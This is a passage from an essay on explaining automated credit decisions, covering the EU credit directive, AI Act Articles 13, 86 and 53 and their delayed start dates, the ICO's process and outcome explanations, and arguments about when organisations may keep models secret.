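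The European Union's newer consumer credit law, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), covers such cases. It requires lenders to assess whether a borrower can repay. Global Relay, a compliance firm, reports that borrowers can ask for human intervention and a comprehensible explanation whenever that assessment "involves" automated processing, so these rights apply even if an officer signs the decision. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023).

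### Three audiences in the AI Act

The GDPR follows the personal data, while the EU's AI Act deals with the systems and the companies that make and use them. Three of its articles require information for different people. The starting dates below come from the amended law, as set out in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* and the amending regulation:

| | Who must act | For whom | What they get | Starting date |
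|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Maker of a high-risk system | The deployer | Output it can interpret, and instructions | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
| Article 86 | Deployer | The affected person | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Article 53 | Maker of a general-purpose model | Authorities, companies building on the model, and the public | Technical documents, or for the public a summary of the training content | 2 August 2025 |

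Article 13 comes closest to requiring a clear model, because it governs how companies design their systems. But according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a system is transparent enough if deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The law thus defines transparency for a particular observer and purpose, as does the compromise based on Beisbart's account. A neural network could pass if the bank's staff knew what 0.41 meant and when not to rely on it. The system's instructions must state how accurate it is and what could make it less accurate. They must also cover its performance for particular groups, but only "when appropriate". Article 13 gives the applicant no right to see these instructions.

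The article was due to apply to credit scoring from August 2026. A month before that, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it by 16 months, to December 2027, because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late and this had made compliance harder than expected. The Act will apply to systems already in use by the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that introduces its network in November 2027 and makes no significant change to its design could therefore avoid the high-risk duties for as long as it keeps the network. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

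It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It isn't among the postponed articles, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, another law firm's summary, explains that the amendment doesn't change other starting dates. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then. An applicant could reply that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 by name if they had wanted to delay it, but she can't rely on the article until a court decides the question.

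*Article 86*, on the European Commission's site, gives a right to an explanation to people affected by a decision that a deployer took "on the basis of" an AI system's output, so it also covers decisions that a human made with the AI's help. But the right applies only where no other EU law already provides it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an argument that it may therefore add little in practice to what the GDPR already provides. It adds even less for consumer loans, which the credit directive also covers. It could matter more to a job applicant whom a human recruiter turned down after looking at an AI system's score.

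BEUC, a European federation of consumer groups, wants Article 86 to do more. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it argues that an explanation should help people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, and complain to the authorities. It also wants deployers to send explanations without waiting for a request. It warns that without official guidelines, the right could become a "purely formal obligation".

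I doubt that one letter can do all of this. A good explanation can show the applicant that the bank recorded her debts wrongly, but not whether the developer tested the network properly. Checking that is a job for a regulator, and the 2026 amendment helps somewhat. It sets out how bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can get documents about an AI system through the authority that supervises it. It also lets more organisations, including deployers, use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias when strictly necessary.

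The disclosures required by Article 53 are mainly for specialists. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, makers of general-purpose models must describe their training and testing to the authorities on request, and tell companies that build on a model what it can and can't do. The public gets only the training summary. Most open-source models are exempt from both kinds of technical documentation if their makers publish the weights, the model's architecture and information on its use. Under this exemption, publishing the model substitutes for documenting how the company made it. The low scores of several open-weight developers in the Transparency Index suggest that this is a poor substitute.

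### Explaining the process and explaining the outcome

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells organisations to consider two kinds of explanation. According to its guidance *What goes into an explanation?*, as it stood in 2024, a process-based explanation shows that an organisation designed and used its system responsibly, and an outcome-based explanation gives the reasons for a particular decision in everyday language.

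The guidance applies this split to six subjects. Safety and impact are two of them, and the other four might look like this for the lender:

| Subject | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | How the bank chose a model it could explain | The missed payment took her below the cutoff |
| Data | Where the 50,000 loan records came from | Which facts about her the bank used, and their sources |
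| Fairness | How the bank looked for proxies such as postcode | Whether the bank treated similar applicants the same way |
| Responsibility | Who built and approved the model | How she can ask for a human review |

The left-hand column covers openness about how the system was made, and the right-hand column mostly covers transparency to a person. The ICO treats both as parts of justifying a decision to the person it affects, and Müller thought a refused applicant wanted that justification. The ICO also expects organisations to adjust the detail they give to staff, affected people and auditors.

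A bank can easily substitute one kind of explanation for the other, though. A process explanation is the same for every applicant, so the bank can write it once and have its lawyers check it. An outcome explanation takes work for each decision and may give the applicant grounds for a complaint. A bank that wants to look open at low cost will probably write a lot about its procedures and very little about her missed payment. Outcome explanations also have limits, since someone refused under the district rule could learn exactly why and still not know that the rule mostly excludes one group.

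### When the decision-maker prefers secrecy

A law article posted in November 2026, *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, examines the reasons organisations give for keeping their systems secret. It treats public bodies and some private ones as agents that make decisions on the public's behalf but have their own interests. Secrecy can protect a good system from cheats and competitors, but it can also hide a bad system from people who would object to it, so regulators shouldn't take an organisation's word for why it keeps a system secret.

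Take the worry that applicants will game the system. According to the article, disclosure creates a serious risk of this only if four conditions hold:

1. The model relies on imperfect stand-ins for what the organisation really wants to know.
2. The disclosure concerns something that people can change.
3. Changing it is worth the cost to them.
4. The change improves their result without making them any more deserving of it.

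Telling the applicant that missed payments count against her fails the last condition, since someone who starts paying on time is a better borrower. Telling her that the 21-parameter network penalises her long service could meet all four conditions, because she could change jobs and get the loan without becoming more likely to repay it. The bank would then have a real reason for secrecy, but only because of a fault in its model, which it could fix.

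The main argument for trade secrecy is that companies won't invest in new products if rivals can copy them at once. Normally a rival can buy the product and take it apart, so the secret doesn't last for ever. Nobody can do this with a lending model, because each applicant sees only her own result. The bank also collects loan records in the course of its business, so it may have built the model cheaply even though rivals could never reproduce it. The case for secrecy is weakest when a government builds a model with public money, because the government has no investment to recover from customers. Dun & Bradstreet has a better case because it sells its credit assessments.

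The article proposes first disclosing error rates and the results for different groups, which help neither cheats nor competitors. Large differences between groups, or errors that mostly go one way, would create a presumption that the organisation must disclose more. The organisation could rebut this presumption by justifying the pattern. Further disclosures could vary by audience, so a regulator might see details that competitors don't.

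This would work well against the district rule if someone could count its errors. A real bank can't, because it doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid unless it lends to some of them as a test. If it records applicants' groups, it does know how many people it refused in each, and those figures would be enough to start asking questions. The choice of error rate also matters, since the bank would rather publish the share of refusals that were mistakes, which is the same for both groups.

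### Starting with the reader

Much of what companies publish doesn't help readers make decisions. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) propose that AI companies first identify a report's readers and the decisions those readers have to make. They borrow a test from financial reporting, under which information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the main readers' decisions. A benchmark score may be useful to a researcher or a customer but is unlikely to mean much to an investor. They also propose that companies report regularly and in the same format, so that readers can compare them.

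The proposal concerns company reports for investors, governments, campaigners and researchers. Its two writers have an interest in it, since Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which drafted recommendations for such reports, and Allison-Hope has Partnership on AI as a client. But the test also works for the lender. The 86 per cent test score could influence another bank considering buying the points table, while the refused applicant needs to hear about her missed payment. The IEEE's transparency standard likewise sorts its requirements by audience.

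The weakness is that someone has to choose the audience. A company that chooses its own will be tempted to favor investors, who can fund it, over applicants, who can cause it problems. The AI Act avoids this by specifying the audience in law, but the law is slow to change if it specifies the wrong one.

### Who bears the cost

A law requiring clear models, such as Rudin's rule for high-stakes decisions, would place most of the burden on the developer and might reduce accuracy somewhat. But explanations would become easy to provide, because a bank could send every applicant the same table with their own points marked.

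Documentation rules also burden developers, especially small firms. Postponing the rules eases that burden but leaves the people the systems assess without the rules' protection in the meantime.

Organisations covered by the GDPR must tell people about the logic of automated decisions around the time they collect the data, as well as on request. These notices cost companies little, but many people probably never read them. An applicant filling in a form has little reason to study how the bank might refuse her until it does, which is an argument for BEUC's idea of sending explanations with the decision. The bank would have to write more letters, but it could put the reason in the first line and the rest below for anyone who wants it.

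Waiting for people to ask saves the bank that work, but those who don't ask learn nothing, and those who do may wait years. CK won a final ruling in October 2019 over a contract worth €10 a month. The EU court gave its answer in February 2025, and the case went back to Vienna, where judges still had to decide what the company must tell her.
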